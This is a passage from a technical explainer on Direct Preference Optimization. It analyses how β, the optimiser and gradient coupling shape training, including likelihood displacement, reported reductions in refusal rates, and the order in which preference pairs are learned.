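If β is no more than 2τ, the weight starts at or below the tolerance, so the pair never moves. Kruzhilov calls this the dead zone. Above 2τ, the final margin rises quickly with β, reaches a maximum of 0.278/τ at β ≈ 4.6τ, and then declines. At that maximum, βΔ* = 1.278, which is also the value of βΔ at which a pair with a fixed margin gets its largest weight.

With τ = 0.0006, the dead zone ends at β = 0.0012. The peak is at β = 0.00275, where the rule gives a margin of 464 nats. The next table compares the rule with the results of a denser sweep, measured on held-out pairs.

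| β | Margin from the rule, τ = 0.0006 | Measured mean margin | Measured KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0 (dead zone) | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0 (dead zone) | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.0025 | 461 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.003 | 462 | 152 | 0.99 |
| 0.005 | 398 | 120 | 0.84 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.02 | 174 | 45 | 0.29 |
| 0.075 | 64 | 22 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 29 | 15 | 0.02 |

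The rule describes the limit for a single pair, while the measurements average over about 1,920 pairs, so the measured margins should be smaller. Between β = 0.002 and β = 0.02, the measured margins are about a quarter to a third of the rule's values, and the two columns rise and fall together. This agreement is weaker evidence for the rule than an independent test would be, because Kruzhilov estimated τ from the position of the peak in the same sweep. A second estimate of τ, fitted to the shape of the whole curve, gave 0.00064, but it used the same data.

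The name "dead zone" also overstates what happened. With β at 0.001, inside the predicted dead zone, the policy's KL divergence was larger than with β at 0.02. A peak also doesn't require a threshold. In the earlier calculation with three labels in four, a fixed number of steps was enough to make the distance peak at an intermediate β, and at small β the margin shrank gradually instead of vanishing. The sweep is good evidence that the distance peaks at an intermediate β under SGD, but it does not establish that a tolerance on the weight causes the peak.

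The peak's position depends on the learning rate, so it should not be read as a recommended setting. In Kruzhilov's account, τ is inversely proportional to the learning rate and to the squared length of g, so halving the learning rate would double τ and move both the edge of the dead zone and the peak to values of β twice as large. Kruzhilov gives 0.01 to 0.2 as the standard range for DPO, and in this sweep that whole range lies to the right of the peak. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.2 reduced the mean margin by a factor of 5. The standard reading correctly predicts a decrease but overstates its size, since an ideal margin proportional to 1/β would have fallen by a factor of 20.

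The sweep also adds more recent evidence on misranked pairs. Kruzhilov measured −log σ of the policy's own log-probability gap on held-out pairs, without β or the reference model. This value is near zero when the policy ranks a pair correctly by a large gap, and near the size of the gap when it badly misranks one. It averaged 13.9 nats at β = 0.0005 and 9.9 nats at the best setting, so even the run with the widest margins left some held-out pairs misranked by many nats.

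### The same loss can hide different policies

The DPO loss depends on β and the margin Δ only through their product. A margin of 100 with β at 0.01 and a margin of 50 with β at 0.02 both give a loss of 0.313, although the first policy has moved twice as far on that pair. When β is very small, the loss barely changes. With β at 0.001, a margin of 28 nats lowers it from 0.693 to 0.679.

To show the practical consequence, Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with two settings, β = 0.01 with a learning rate of 0.001 and β = 0.02 with a learning rate of 0.0005. Each setting ran for six epochs (passes over the data) with four random seeds.

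| Measure after training | β = 0.01, learning rate 0.001 | β = 0.02, learning rate 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation DPO loss | 0.5210 | 0.5219 |
| KL per token | 0.814 | 0.278 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | 48.6% | 62.4% |
| IFEval, prompts fully satisfied (strict) | 78.2% | 79.8% |

The losses are almost identical, but the first policy is about three times as far from the reference model by KL divergence. It also scores 14 percentage points lower on AlpacaEval 2 and lower by a smaller margin on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct judged AlpacaEval 2, so these win rates are not comparable with those Meng and colleagues obtained with GPT-4 Turbo.

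This comparison separates the two effects of β better than the sweep does. SGD multiplies the gradient by the learning rate, and the learning rate times β is 0.00001 in both runs. Their first updates therefore have the same expected size, and the runs differ afterwards in how soon the pairs saturate. With β at 0.02, the pairs saturated at smaller margins, and the policy stayed closer to the reference model and scored better. When the size of the first update is held fixed, the standard reading again predicts the right order.

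Kruzhilov found similar but less consistent results on other datasets and with another model. On HelpSteer3, runs with β at 0.05 and 0.1 had nearly equal validation losses, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of ten. With a 3-billion-parameter Ministral model, the difference was six- to eightfold. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the losses did not fully coincide, and the KL divergences differed by a factor of 1.8 to 3.1. Each of these comparisons used a single seed.

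The DPO loss therefore has a different meaning at each value of β. Developers can use it to track progress within one run, but to choose between values of β they need other measurements, such as KL divergence, the margin itself or the quality of generated answers.

### Removing β from the size of the update

Kruzhilov proposes dividing the loss by β and subtracting a constant:

( log(1 + e^(−βΔ)) − log 2 ) / β

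The function log(1 + e^z) is called softplus, and the constant makes the loss zero at a margin of zero, hence the name *centred softplus*. Dividing by a positive number and subtracting a constant does not change which policy minimises the loss, but the division changes the pair weight to σ(−βΔ), the relative weight alone. Every pair therefore starts with a weight of 0.5 whatever β is, and β controls only saturation.

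Under SGD, the rescaled loss is equivalent to ordinary DPO with a different learning rate. With β at 0.01, a learning rate of 0.00001 on the rescaled loss produces the same updates as 0.001 on the ordinary loss. Kruzhilov checked the equivalence on HelpSteer3 with eight pairs of runs. The length-controlled win rates were 54.7% for ordinary DPO and 55.5% for the rescaled loss, with no statistically significant difference on any measure. Kruzhilov proposed the rescaling to make the settings easier to interpret, and does not claim that it produces better models than a well-tuned DPO run.

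The stopping rule becomes simpler too. Setting σ(−βΔ) = τ gives

Δ* = (1/β) · log( (1 − τ)/τ )

The logarithm no longer contains β, so the margin is exactly proportional to 1/β and has no dead zone or peak. If τ is 0.06 on this new scale, the rule gives 275 nats at β = 0.01, the same as under the ordinary loss. It gives 1,376 nats at β = 0.002, where the ordinary loss gives 424, and 28 nats at β = 0.1, where the ordinary loss gives 51.

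The rescaled loss can also differ between runs that have similar ordinary losses. In a three-epoch version of the UltraFeedback comparison, the final rescaled training losses were −17.5 with β at 0.01 and −9.0 with β at 0.02. If two runs have the same βΔ, their rescaled losses differ by a factor equal to the ratio of their β values, which is 2 here.

As β approaches zero, the ordinary loss approaches the constant log 2, and training stops. The rescaled loss instead approaches −Δ/2, so each pair pushes the parameters along g with a constant weight of one half, however large its margin. Apart from the factor of one half, this is the unlikelihood training from the previous section, which ignores the reference model and produced meaningless text.

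Kruzhilov describes β = 0 as a limiting case, not a recommended default. In runs on HelpSteer3, it was less stable than any positive β, though it was among the settings that separated the held-out pairs most strongly. That separation is weak evidence of a usable model, because an unbounded loss can keep falling while the text gets worse. Whether training at β = 0 harms the model depends on the learning rate and how early training stops.

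As β grows without limit, the rescaled loss approaches the larger of −Δ and zero, a hinge loss that penalises a pair only if its margin is negative. Cho's blog post *Continued musing on DPO* uses a hinge version of the loss to analyse what DPO learns. When the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, every margin is zero and the hinge loss is already at its minimum, so Cho expects almost no learning. He extends this conclusion to the original loss, but it does not hold there, because every pair starts with a relative weight of 0.5 at any finite β.

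In DPO, the same β multiplies the policy's log-probability gap and the reference model's gap. Cho's post gives the reference term its own coefficient, γ, because two reference models can rank all responses in the same order and still differ in how sharply they separate them. In standard DPO, every pair starts training with a relative weight of one half, whatever the value of β. If γ is smaller than β, pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly start above one half, and pairs that it ranks correctly start below.

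### AdamW hides part of the effect

Most of Kruzhilov's main experiments used SGD, but developers usually train language models with AdamW. AdamW divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. If β multiplies every gradient by the same number, it multiplies this estimate too, and the number cancels out of the update.

The cancellation is not exact, because AdamW adds a small constant to the divisor for numerical stability, by default 10⁻⁸. Writing m for the running average of the gradient and v for the running average of its square, both with the leading β taken out, the update is

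learning rate × m / ( √v + 10⁻⁸/β )

When β is large enough, the second term in the divisor is negligible and the step does not depend on the leading β. When β is extremely small, the second term dominates and the step shrinks in proportion to β, as under SGD. Kruzhilov estimated the β at which the step falls to half its full size. At the start of training, this threshold was about 0.00001 for a Mamba-2 model on Anthropic's data and 0.00000065 for Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback. Both thresholds fell by orders of magnitude later in training, as the gradients grew.

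Kruzhilov confirmed that training with AdamW can stall, but only at tiny values of β. On UltraFeedback, runs with β at 0.000001 or below stayed close to the reference model, while a run with β at 0.001 clearly learned. In the standard range of 0.01 to 0.2, AdamW almost completely removes the effect of β on step size.

β still controls saturation under AdamW, because the optimiser rescales the combined gradient and cannot restore the balance between pairs within it. A pair with a margin of −20 still outweighs one with a margin of +20 by a factor of e^(20β). For developers who use AdamW and ordinary values of β, this is the more important effect, and the peak in the SGD sweep is a poor guide to their runs.

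The evidence has other limits. The paper is a preprint by a single author. Its models have between 2.7 and 4 billion parameters, and all the training used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The proportionality between β and the gradient follows from the loss, so it will hold for any model. But the position of the peak, the differences in KL divergence and the 14-point gap may change with larger models or full fine-tuning.

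### When the loss uses log-probabilities per token

SimPO's β values look much larger than DPO's because they multiply differences in average log-probability per token, which are much smaller than differences in total log-probability. For two responses of 200 tokens each, a SimPO β of 2 multiplies the difference in total log-probability by 0.01, and a β of 10 multiplies it by 0.05.

*ξ-DPO* argues that this β is more than a simple scaling factor. Raising it strengthens the gradients of pairs that the model orders wrongly and weakens those of pairs that it already separates well. The paper notes that at a per-token gap of 0.5 nats, the gradient is close to zero when β is 10 but still active when β is 5. The corresponding weights are 0.07 and 0.38 if SimPO's target γ is left out, as it is in the paper's example.

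Doubling β raises the weight of every pair with a gap below 0.881/β, where β is the value before doubling, and lowers the weight of every pair with a larger gap. When β doubles from 5 to 10, this boundary is 0.176 nats per token. The same formula applies to DPO's margins, so doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the weight of pairs with margins above 8.8 nats. Correctly ordered pairs with small gaps therefore gain weight too, which the paper's division into two regions leaves out.

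*ξ-DPO* uses this filtering to explain why the best β depends on the data. It quotes the following win rates from the paper that introduced β-DPO, a method that adjusts β during training (discussed further in the section on deliberate reweighting). The chosen and rejected responses are close in reward in low-gap data and far apart in high-gap data.

| Data | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
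| Low gap | 43% | 37% | 33% |
| High gap | 7% | 28% | 31% |

According to *ξ-DPO*, a small β suits low-gap data because it lets many similar pairs contribute evenly, while a large β suits high-gap data because it gives more weight to pairs the model ranks in the wrong order and filters out those that are already far apart. Kruzhilov's results suggest another possible explanation, that β also changes how far the policy moves. At β = 0.1 the policy may have moved too far on the high-gap data, and we cannot tell from the win rates whether this or filtering explains the results.

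*ξ-DPO* varied SimPO's target γ when training Pythia 2.8B on low-gap data with β at 2 and on high-gap data with β at 10. Lowering γ from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3.2% to 49.5% on low-gap data, but changed it only from 31.5% to 30.2% on high-gap data. The paper concludes that the effect of γ depends on the gaps in the dataset.

This conclusion is uncertain because β also differed between the two datasets. SimPO's relative weight falls to one half when the per-token gap reaches γ/β. With γ at 6, that gap is 3 nats when β is 2, but only 0.6 nats when β is 10. Few pairs will ever reach a gap of 3 nats per token, where the chosen response's tokens are on average about 20 times as probable as the rejected one's. The run that scored 3.2% used β = 2, so it trained with almost no saturation, much like the rescaled DPO loss at β = 0. Its failure may be due more to the missing saturation than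 to the kind of data.

*ξ-DPO* removes β from the loss by dividing the difference between the two average log-probabilities by the absolute value of their sum. Any coefficient that multiplies both averages cancels out, and the ratio always lies between −1 and 1. The remaining setting, ξ, is the target for this ratio. The paper recommends measuring the ratios on the data before training and setting ξ between their 90th and 95th percentiles for low-gap data, or between the 97th and 99.9th for high-gap data. This replaces a search over β and γ, although choosing the percentile still requires some judgement.

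### Choosing β in practice

The original default for β is 0.1 and the standard range is 0.01 to 0.2, but researchers also use values well outside that range. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* uses coefficients of up to 2.

Lambert considers β easier to tune in DPO than in online reinforcement learning, but adds that the best value depends on the model and the data. It also depends on the optimiser. With SGD, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 requires a learning rate ten times as high to keep the first updates the same size. With AdamW, the first updates stay almost the same size without any adjustment. If the loss averages over tokens, the best value also depends on response length, since a β of 2 has the same effect on a 200-token pair as a β of 4 on a 400-token pair with the same total log-probabilities.

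## How does one weight act on two responses?

The pair weight βσ(−βΔ) multiplies the difference between the two responses' gradients, so it pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down with equal weight. Because both responses depend on the same parameters, each push also changes the other's probability. The chosen response can therefore lose probability during training even as the margin grows. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

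### One step, two log-probabilities

Let g_c and g_r be the gradients of log π(y_c | x) and log π(y_r | x), so that g = g_c − g_r. With learning rate η and pair weight w, one plain gradient step on a single pair adds ηw(g_c − g_r) to the parameters. For a small step, the change in a log-probability is roughly the inner product of its gradient with the step (multiply matching entries and add up the products). This gives

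change in log π(y_c | x) ≈ ηw( ‖g_c‖² − g_c·g_r )

change in log π(y_r | x) ≈ ηw( g_c·g_r − ‖g_r‖² )

where ‖g_c‖ is the length of g_c. Subtracting the second line from the first gives ηw‖g_c − g_r‖², which is never negative, so the margin grows. Nothing forces the first line to be positive.

For a single pair, the weight scales both lines but cannot change their signs, because it is always positive. The signs depend on how the inner product g_c·g_r compares with the squared lengths of g_c and g_r. In the table, g_c is (2, 0) and ηw is 0.01.

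| Rejected gradient g_r | g_c·g_r | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 3) | −2 | +0.06 | −0.12 | +0.18 |
| (3, 1) | 6 | −0.02 | −0.04 | +0.02 |
| (1, 0.5) | 2 | +0.02 | +0.0075 | +0.0125 |

With g_r = (3, 1), pushing the chosen response up adds 0.04 to its log-probability, but pushing the rejected response down subtracts 0.06 from it. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) derives these three cases and calls the coupling *gradient entanglement*.

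The weight depends only on the margin, so at a given margin it is the same whether the chosen response has gained or lost log-probability. If the gradients stayed fixed, the pair with g_r = (3, 1) would lose one nat of chosen log-probability for every nat of margin it gained. At a margin of 30 with β at 0.1, its chosen response would have lost 30 nats and its relative weight would be 0.047, the same as for a pair whose chosen response had gained 15 nats. A smaller weight would only have delayed the loss. The pair's margin also grows at a ninth of the speed of the margin for the pair with g_r = (−1, 3), so its weight stays high for longer.

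In a batch, the weights can also affect the direction of the change. The change in one chosen response's log-probability is then a sum of contributions from many pairs, and the weights determine which contributions dominate. AdamW also changes the inner products, because it rescales each parameter's update separately.

### Why shared wording lowers the chosen response

The chosen response's probability falls when the cosine of the angle between the chosen and rejected gradients exceeds ‖g_c‖/‖g_r‖. Since a cosine cannot exceed 1, this can happen only if the rejected gradient is longer than the chosen one, however similar their directions. Pairs that differ in one word and then continue identically can easily meet both conditions.

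Suppose the Canberra and Sydney sentences differ only in the name of the city, and the policy gives Canberra a probability of 0.3 and Sydney 0.5 at that point. The words before the city cancel, but the words after it don't, because the model predicts them from different contexts. Suppose each of these later words has a probability of 0.9 after "Canberra" and 0.6 after "Sydney", and that one alternative word has the remaining probability. The gradient of the later word's log-probability with respect to the raw scores for that word and its alternative is (0.1, −0.1) in the chosen sentence and (0.4, −0.4) in the rejected one. The two gradients point in the same direction, but the rejected one is four times as large.

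In units of ηw, the log-probability of each shared word in the chosen sentence therefore changes by 0.02 − 0.08 = −0.06, while that of the city name rises by 1 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.2. Twenty shared words after the city cancel this gain, and more than twenty lower the log-probability of the whole sentence. The example follows a theorem by Yuan and colleagues, which assumes that the shared words are more probable after the chosen word than after the rejected one, and that an update in one context carries over to the other.

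The prediction was tested by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. When the responses were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", training raised the probability of the chosen response. When both responses continued with the same words, training lowered the chosen response's probability, and lowered it more when the shared ending was longer. The gradients for matching words were closely aligned, while those for "positive" and "negative" had a negative inner product.

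The experiment supports the role of shared endings better than it supports the exact condition. In both formats with endings, the probability of the chosen response fell even though the measured gradients satisfied the condition for it to rise. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation was too loose. Another possible cause is that the condition considers only one pair at a time, whereas all the pairs in these datasets ended in the same words, so training on each pair affected the same predictions.

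In experiments on Reddit summaries with Mistral 7B, DPO lowered the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses. Losses with an extra term that rewards the chosen response's log-probability raised that log-probability instead. The extra term increases the coefficient of ‖g_c‖² and leaves the push against the rejected response unchanged.

### Displacement without shared words

Razin and colleagues found severe displacement even with one-token responses. The model had to say whether it agreed with a statement in the prompt. After SFT, they trained each model with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt and repeated this ten times. The table gives the average probability of the chosen token before DPO and after its largest drop.

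| Model | Chosen over rejected | Before | After largest drop | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 | 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | variants of "no" and "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | variants of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 | 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | variants of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

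Razin and colleagues call displacement *benign* when the shift in probability is harmless, such as from "Yes" to the same word with a space in front. They call it *catastrophic* when the probability goes to a much worse response, as when training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" makes it say "Yes".

Yuan and colleagues prove that a single-token chosen response gains probability, which seems to contradict these results. The analyses differ in whether the hidden state, which represents the text so far, can change. A language model scores a possible next token by taking the inner product of this state with a vector for that token. Yuan and colleagues keep the hidden state fixed and assume that the model starts out undecided between several tokens. Razin and colleagues let the hidden state change, and DPO moves it in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction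 removes much of what the two words have in common. Any token whose vector points in the direction of what remains gets a higher score, and if the score for "Yes" rises more than the score for "No", then "No" loses probability.

For longer responses, they derive a *centred hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score. If H_c and H_r are the sums of the hidden states over the chosen and the rejected response, the score is

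H_c·H_r − ‖H_c‖²

This score is the bracket from the equation for the chosen response, with its sign reversed and hidden states in place of gradients. A high score should therefore predict a fall in the chosen response's probability. To test this, Razin and colleagues ranked UltraFeedback pairs by score, took a group of 512 from each of five points in the ranking, and trained on each group separately. The probability of chosen responses fell most in the groups with the highest scores and rose in those with the lowest. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another, did not predict the falls.

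Near-identical wording can cause displacement, but in ordinary preference data it poorly predicts where displacement happens. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one. Hidden states nearly always have positive inner products, so each extra token in the rejected response tends to increase H_c·H_r.

The most serious result is that DPO can make models less likely to refuse unsafe requests, even when refusals are the preferred responses. Razin and colleagues had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each of a set of unsafe requests, labelled refusals as better, and trained each model on its own pairs. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. DPO reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts.

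Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores prevented the drop. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less than filtering did. The filter mostly kept pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer, so a simpler rule that discards pairs of the same type might have worked equally well. These experiments used models from 2024 with up to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, which suggests that displacement may often be benign there.

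### Does DPO lower rejected responses faster than it raises chosen ones?

Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, claim that it does. They write the loss in terms of the two probability ratios

x_c = π(y_c | x)/π_ref(y_c | x) and x_r = π(y_r | x)/π_ref(y_r | x)

and differentiate with respect to each. The derivative for the chosen response is x_r/x_c times the size of the one for the rejected response. Once the margin is positive, this ratio is below 1, and they conclude that DPO concentrates on avoiding bad responses. The argument comes without experiments. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, differentiate with respect to the probabilities themselves, which gives a ratio of π(y_r | x)/π(y_c | x), and blame this imbalance for DPO's weaknesses.

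The two versions can give opposite results for the same pair. The Canberra pair from the first section has a margin of 3, so the ratio used by Feng and colleagues is e^(−3), and the derivative for the rejected response is 20 times that for the chosen one. The ratio used by Ma and colleagues is e^1, because the policy still gives Sydney the higher probability, so the derivative for the chosen response is 2.7 times that for the rejected one.

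The disagreement arises because training updates the parameters, and neither set of derivatives is taken with respect to them. To get the parameter gradient, the chain rule multiplies each derivative with respect to a probability by ∇π, which equals π∇log π. The factor π cancels the 1/π that caused the imbalance. This leaves ∇log π multiplied by the derivatives with respect to the log-probabilities, −βσ(−βΔ) and +βσ(−βΔ), which are equal in size and opposite in sign.

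*InfoPO* (2025) also uses the reciprocal to argue that the gradient becomes extremely large as the rejected response's probability approaches zero. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) attributes a similar dominance to the curvature of the logarithm. But when the gradient of a token's log-probability is taken with respect to the raw scores, the absolute values of its entries sum to 2(1 − p), where p is the token's probability, so the sum never exceeds 2. *3D-Properties* (2024) also finds extreme gradients with respect to the probability of the whole sequence, but reports that token-level gradients for the two responses are on the same scale.

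A theorem by Ma and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Under their simplifying assumptions, DPO changes the scores of the two responses by equal and opposite amounts. Suppose the chosen response has a probability of 0.2, the rejected one has 0.05, and a step changes their scores by +0.1 and −0.1. The chosen response's probability then rises by about 0.017 and the rejected one's falls by about 0.006. The chosen response's probability therefore changes more, which is the opposite of what the derivatives with respect to probability seemed to imply. The rejected response's log-probability does change more, by 0.115 against 0.085, but this difference disappears for long responses, whose probabilities are tiny.

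A weaker form of the claim survives. Adding the two first-order changes gives

ηw( ‖g_c‖² − ‖g_r‖² )

If the chosen response is rising, the rejected one falls faster in log-probability exactly when its gradient is longer. Yuan and colleagues often measured longer rejected gradients in practice. The asymmetry therefore comes from the responses and the network, and it can differ from pair to pair. (It can also change over a run, as the section on overfitting explains.)

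Ma and colleagues support their account with Balanced-DPO, which multiplies the chosen log-ratio by λ and the rejected one by 1 − λ, where

λ = log π(y_r | x) / ( log π(y_c | x) + log π(y_r | x) )

For a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the SafeRLHF dataset, the share of safe responses was 86.2% with Balanced-DPO, compared with 68.2% with DPO. On Anthropic's data, the shares were 81.9% and 78.3%. The cause of these gains is not established. When the two log-probabilities are equal, λ is one half and Balanced-DPO becomes ordinary DPO with β halved, so part of the gain could come from a different β. When the average log-probabilities per token are similar, λ/(1 − λ) is close to the rejected response's length divided by the chosen one's. SimPO's length normalisation sets the same ratio between the two pushes.

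### Which response matters more in the data?

Equal weights do not make the two responses equally useful. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025), a reward model ranked five responses to each prompt by quality, and the researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model on different combinations of them. The figures below are length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates after training on UltraFeedback prompts, averaged over three runs. Before this training, the model scored 12.7%.

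When the chosen response was always the best one, changing the rejected response from second-best to worst raised the win rate from 33.6% to 36.5%. When the rejected response was always the worst one, changing the chosen response from second-worst to best raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. The pattern was similar on Open Assistant 2, but the gains were smaller.

Improving the chosen response in this way also widens the quality gap within the pair, so Pan and colleagues built datasets that separate the two effects. Better chosen responses with nearly the same gap added 7.1 to 8.7 percentage points, while a wider gap with identical chosen responses added only 0.8 to 1.4. Better chosen responses also added more per point on the reward model's scale (2.3 to 4.0 percentage points, compared with 0.3 to 0.9 for wider gaps), so the size of the changes does not explain the difference. On tests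 of general knowledge, instruction following and grade-school mathematics, better chosen responses raised scores by 0.7 to 3.1 points, while wider gaps changed them by less than one point.

Their theory gives a less one-sided picture. If the chosen and rejected responses come independently from distributions π_C and π_R, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · ( π_C(y | x) / π_R(y | x) )^(1/β)

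The distributions π_C and π_R enter with the same power. Pan and colleagues argue that changes to π_R often matter little because they affect responses that π_C rarely produces. In another theorem, they state that DPO does not change the probability of a response that appears in no pair. This cannot hold in general for a language model with shared parameters, since displacement raised the probability of "Yes" in runs whose only pair was "No" and "Never".

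The average of ∇log π over responses drawn from the policy is zero because probabilities sum to one. So if the rejected responses are sampled from the current policy and all weights are close to β/2, their gradients cancel on average, leaving something close to SFT on the chosen responses. In the experiment, this form of DPO reached a win rate of 37.6%, against 35.8% for SFT on the same chosen responses.

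This equivalence does not hold for DPO in general. In the Olmo 3 comparison from the first section, SFT on the chosen responses lowered the benchmark average, while DPO on the same pairs raised it. The rejected responses came from a much weaker model instead of the current policy, so there was no reason to expect their gradients to cancel. High-quality chosen responses help most when they are better than what the model already writes. Otherwise, most of the useful signal may come from the contrast with the rejected response.

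### Weighting individual tokens

A single weight per pair applies equally to every token of the rejected response, including correct facts and sound intermediate steps. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each rejected token its own weight. It computes the inner product of the token's gradient with the chosen response's gradient and with the average chosen gradient over the dataset, then keeps the larger value. A token's weight is as low as 0.27 if penalising it would damage the chosen response, 0.5 if it is neutral, and up to 0.73 if it conflicts with the chosen response. Chosen tokens keep a weight of 1.

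Weakening the push against the whole rejected response would not have the same effect. In the earlier example with g_r = (3, 1), halving that push turns the chosen response's loss of 0.02 into a gain of 0.01. But the rejected response also gains 0.01, so the margin stops growing. Dutulescu and colleagues report that uniform or random weights with the same average did worse than their own.

The GAW-PO experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model trained on about 209,000 pairs. At β = 0.1, the average score over 11 benchmarks and three runs was 41.99 with GAW-PO and 41.02 with DPO. Two benchmarks, on reasoning and coding, accounted for nearly three quarters of the gain, and the score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 33.3 to 29.8. The difference was much larger at small β. DPO did best near β = 0.02 and lost almost all of its performance at 0.002, where GAW-PO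 reached its highest average, 47.8. This fits the idea that lowering the probability of useful tokens in rejected responses causes much of the damage when saturation is weak, although benchmark scores are only indirect evidence of displacement. Computing the weights took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run.

*TLRS-DPO* (Ji and Wan, 2026) instead increases the penalty. It leaves the DPO term unchanged and adds a penalty on the rejected tokens whose probability has risen most relative to the reference model.

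## Which pairs are learned first, and does ordering the data help?

All preference pairs start with the same weight, but their margins grow at different speeds. Pairs with fast-growing margins lose weight sooner, so the slower pairs contribute a rising share of each update. This gives DPO a mild ordering, from faster pairs to slower ones, even when the data are shuffled. Researchers have also tried sorting or filtering the data by difficulty, with partly conflicting results.

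### How the weights drift apart

Consider one pair on its own, with a gradient direction g of constant length, as in the earlier estimate of how many steps it takes to correct a ranking. Let k be the learning rate times the squared length of g, and let t be the number of steps. Each step adds kβσ(−βΔ) to the margin, so u = βΔ grows at a speed of

du/dt = kβ² / (1 + e^u)

Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^u and integrating from u = 0 gives

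u + e^u − 1 = kβ²t

When u is small, the left side is close to 2u, so the margin grows linearly, by about kβ/2 per step. When u is large, e^u dominates, so the margin grows logarithmically and is close to log(kβ²t)/β. With β at 0.1, each doubling of the training time then adds about 7 nats to the margin.

The time a pair needs to reach a given margin is inversely proportional to k. The table shows two pairs whose values of k differ by a factor of ten, which happens when one pair's g is about 3.2 times as long as the other's.

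| Fast pair's u | Slow pair's u | Fast pair's relative weight | Slow pair's relative weight | Slow pair's weight as a multiple of the fast pair's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.269 | 0.467 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.119 | 0.406 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 0.018 | 0.163 | 9.1 |

When the fast pair reaches u = 2, the slow pair has 3.4 times its weight, although the slow pair's own weight has also fallen, from 0.5 to 0.41. The fast pair's margin is still growing almost three times as fast, because its larger k outweighs its smaller weight. Later the slow pair's weight settles near ten times the fast pair's, and the two margins grow at about the same speed. Saturation has then stopped the gap from widening, but the slow pair's margin stays about log(10)/β behind, or 23 nats with β at 0.1.

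AdamW rescales the combined gradient, so its steps do not shrink in proportion when the fast pairs saturate. As a result, some of the slow pair's gain in influence relative to the fast pairs can also become a gain in absolute terms.

### From one pair to many

In real training, every pair's update also moves the margins of other pairs. One step changes the margin of pair i by the learning rate times the batch average of

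βσ(−βΔ_j) · (g_i·g_j)

where j runs over the pairs in the batch. The isolated-pair equation keeps only the term with j = i. In the many DPO runs that pass over the data once, a pair's own gradient enters a single update, and nearly all the growth of its margin comes from other pairs. The equation also ignores changes in g as the network changes, and the decay of the learning rate over a run.

The equation is more realistic as a description of a group of similar pairs. If pairs with the same g make up a share p of the data, and the other pairs do not interfere, the group's margins follow the same equation with k multiplied by p. A preference that appears in 60% of the pairs therefore has ten times the effective k of one that appears in 6%, when their gradients are equally long.

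Groups can also conflict. Suppose that nine tenths of the pairs push along g and one tenth push in exactly the opposite direction. Training comes to rest when the majority reaches u = log 9, or about 2.2. Each majority pair then has a relative weight of 0.1, and each minority pair has 0.9. Late in training, the largest weights can therefore belong to pairs that the model is not learning at all. (Mislabelled pairs are one source of such conflict, and a later section covers them.)

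*Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (2024) addresses the same question for whole behaviours, analysing theoretically how the distribution of preference data affects DPO's dynamics. According to the analysis, DPO tends to prioritise behaviours whose preferences are easy to distinguish, and may neglect crucial ones that are harder to distinguish. This matters most for datasets that cover many topics, because a model whose training stops early may have learned little beyond the obvious preferences. Saturation counteracts this tendency, but is unlikely to reverse the order by itself, since the slow pair never catches up in the two-pair calculation.

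The automatic shift in weight differs from a curriculum. An easy-to-difficult curriculum gives difficult pairs no weight at first, because they have not yet appeared, and gives easy pairs none at the end. In shuffled DPO, the weights depend on the model's current margins, while most curricula fix the order before training. A sorted run combines both effects, because the weight of a late pair depends on how training on the earlier pairs changed its margin.

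### Do models learn pairs in the same order?

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, tested whether some pairs are consistently slow to become separable. They define a pair's *learned step* as the earliest training step after which u stays above 0.4, and they measured it on 300 held-out test pairs from UltraFeedback. They trained each of four models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, on ten different subsets of the data, for a total of 40 runs. Learned steps ranged from 1 to 948, and pairs were learned in a very similar order across subsets, random seeds and models.

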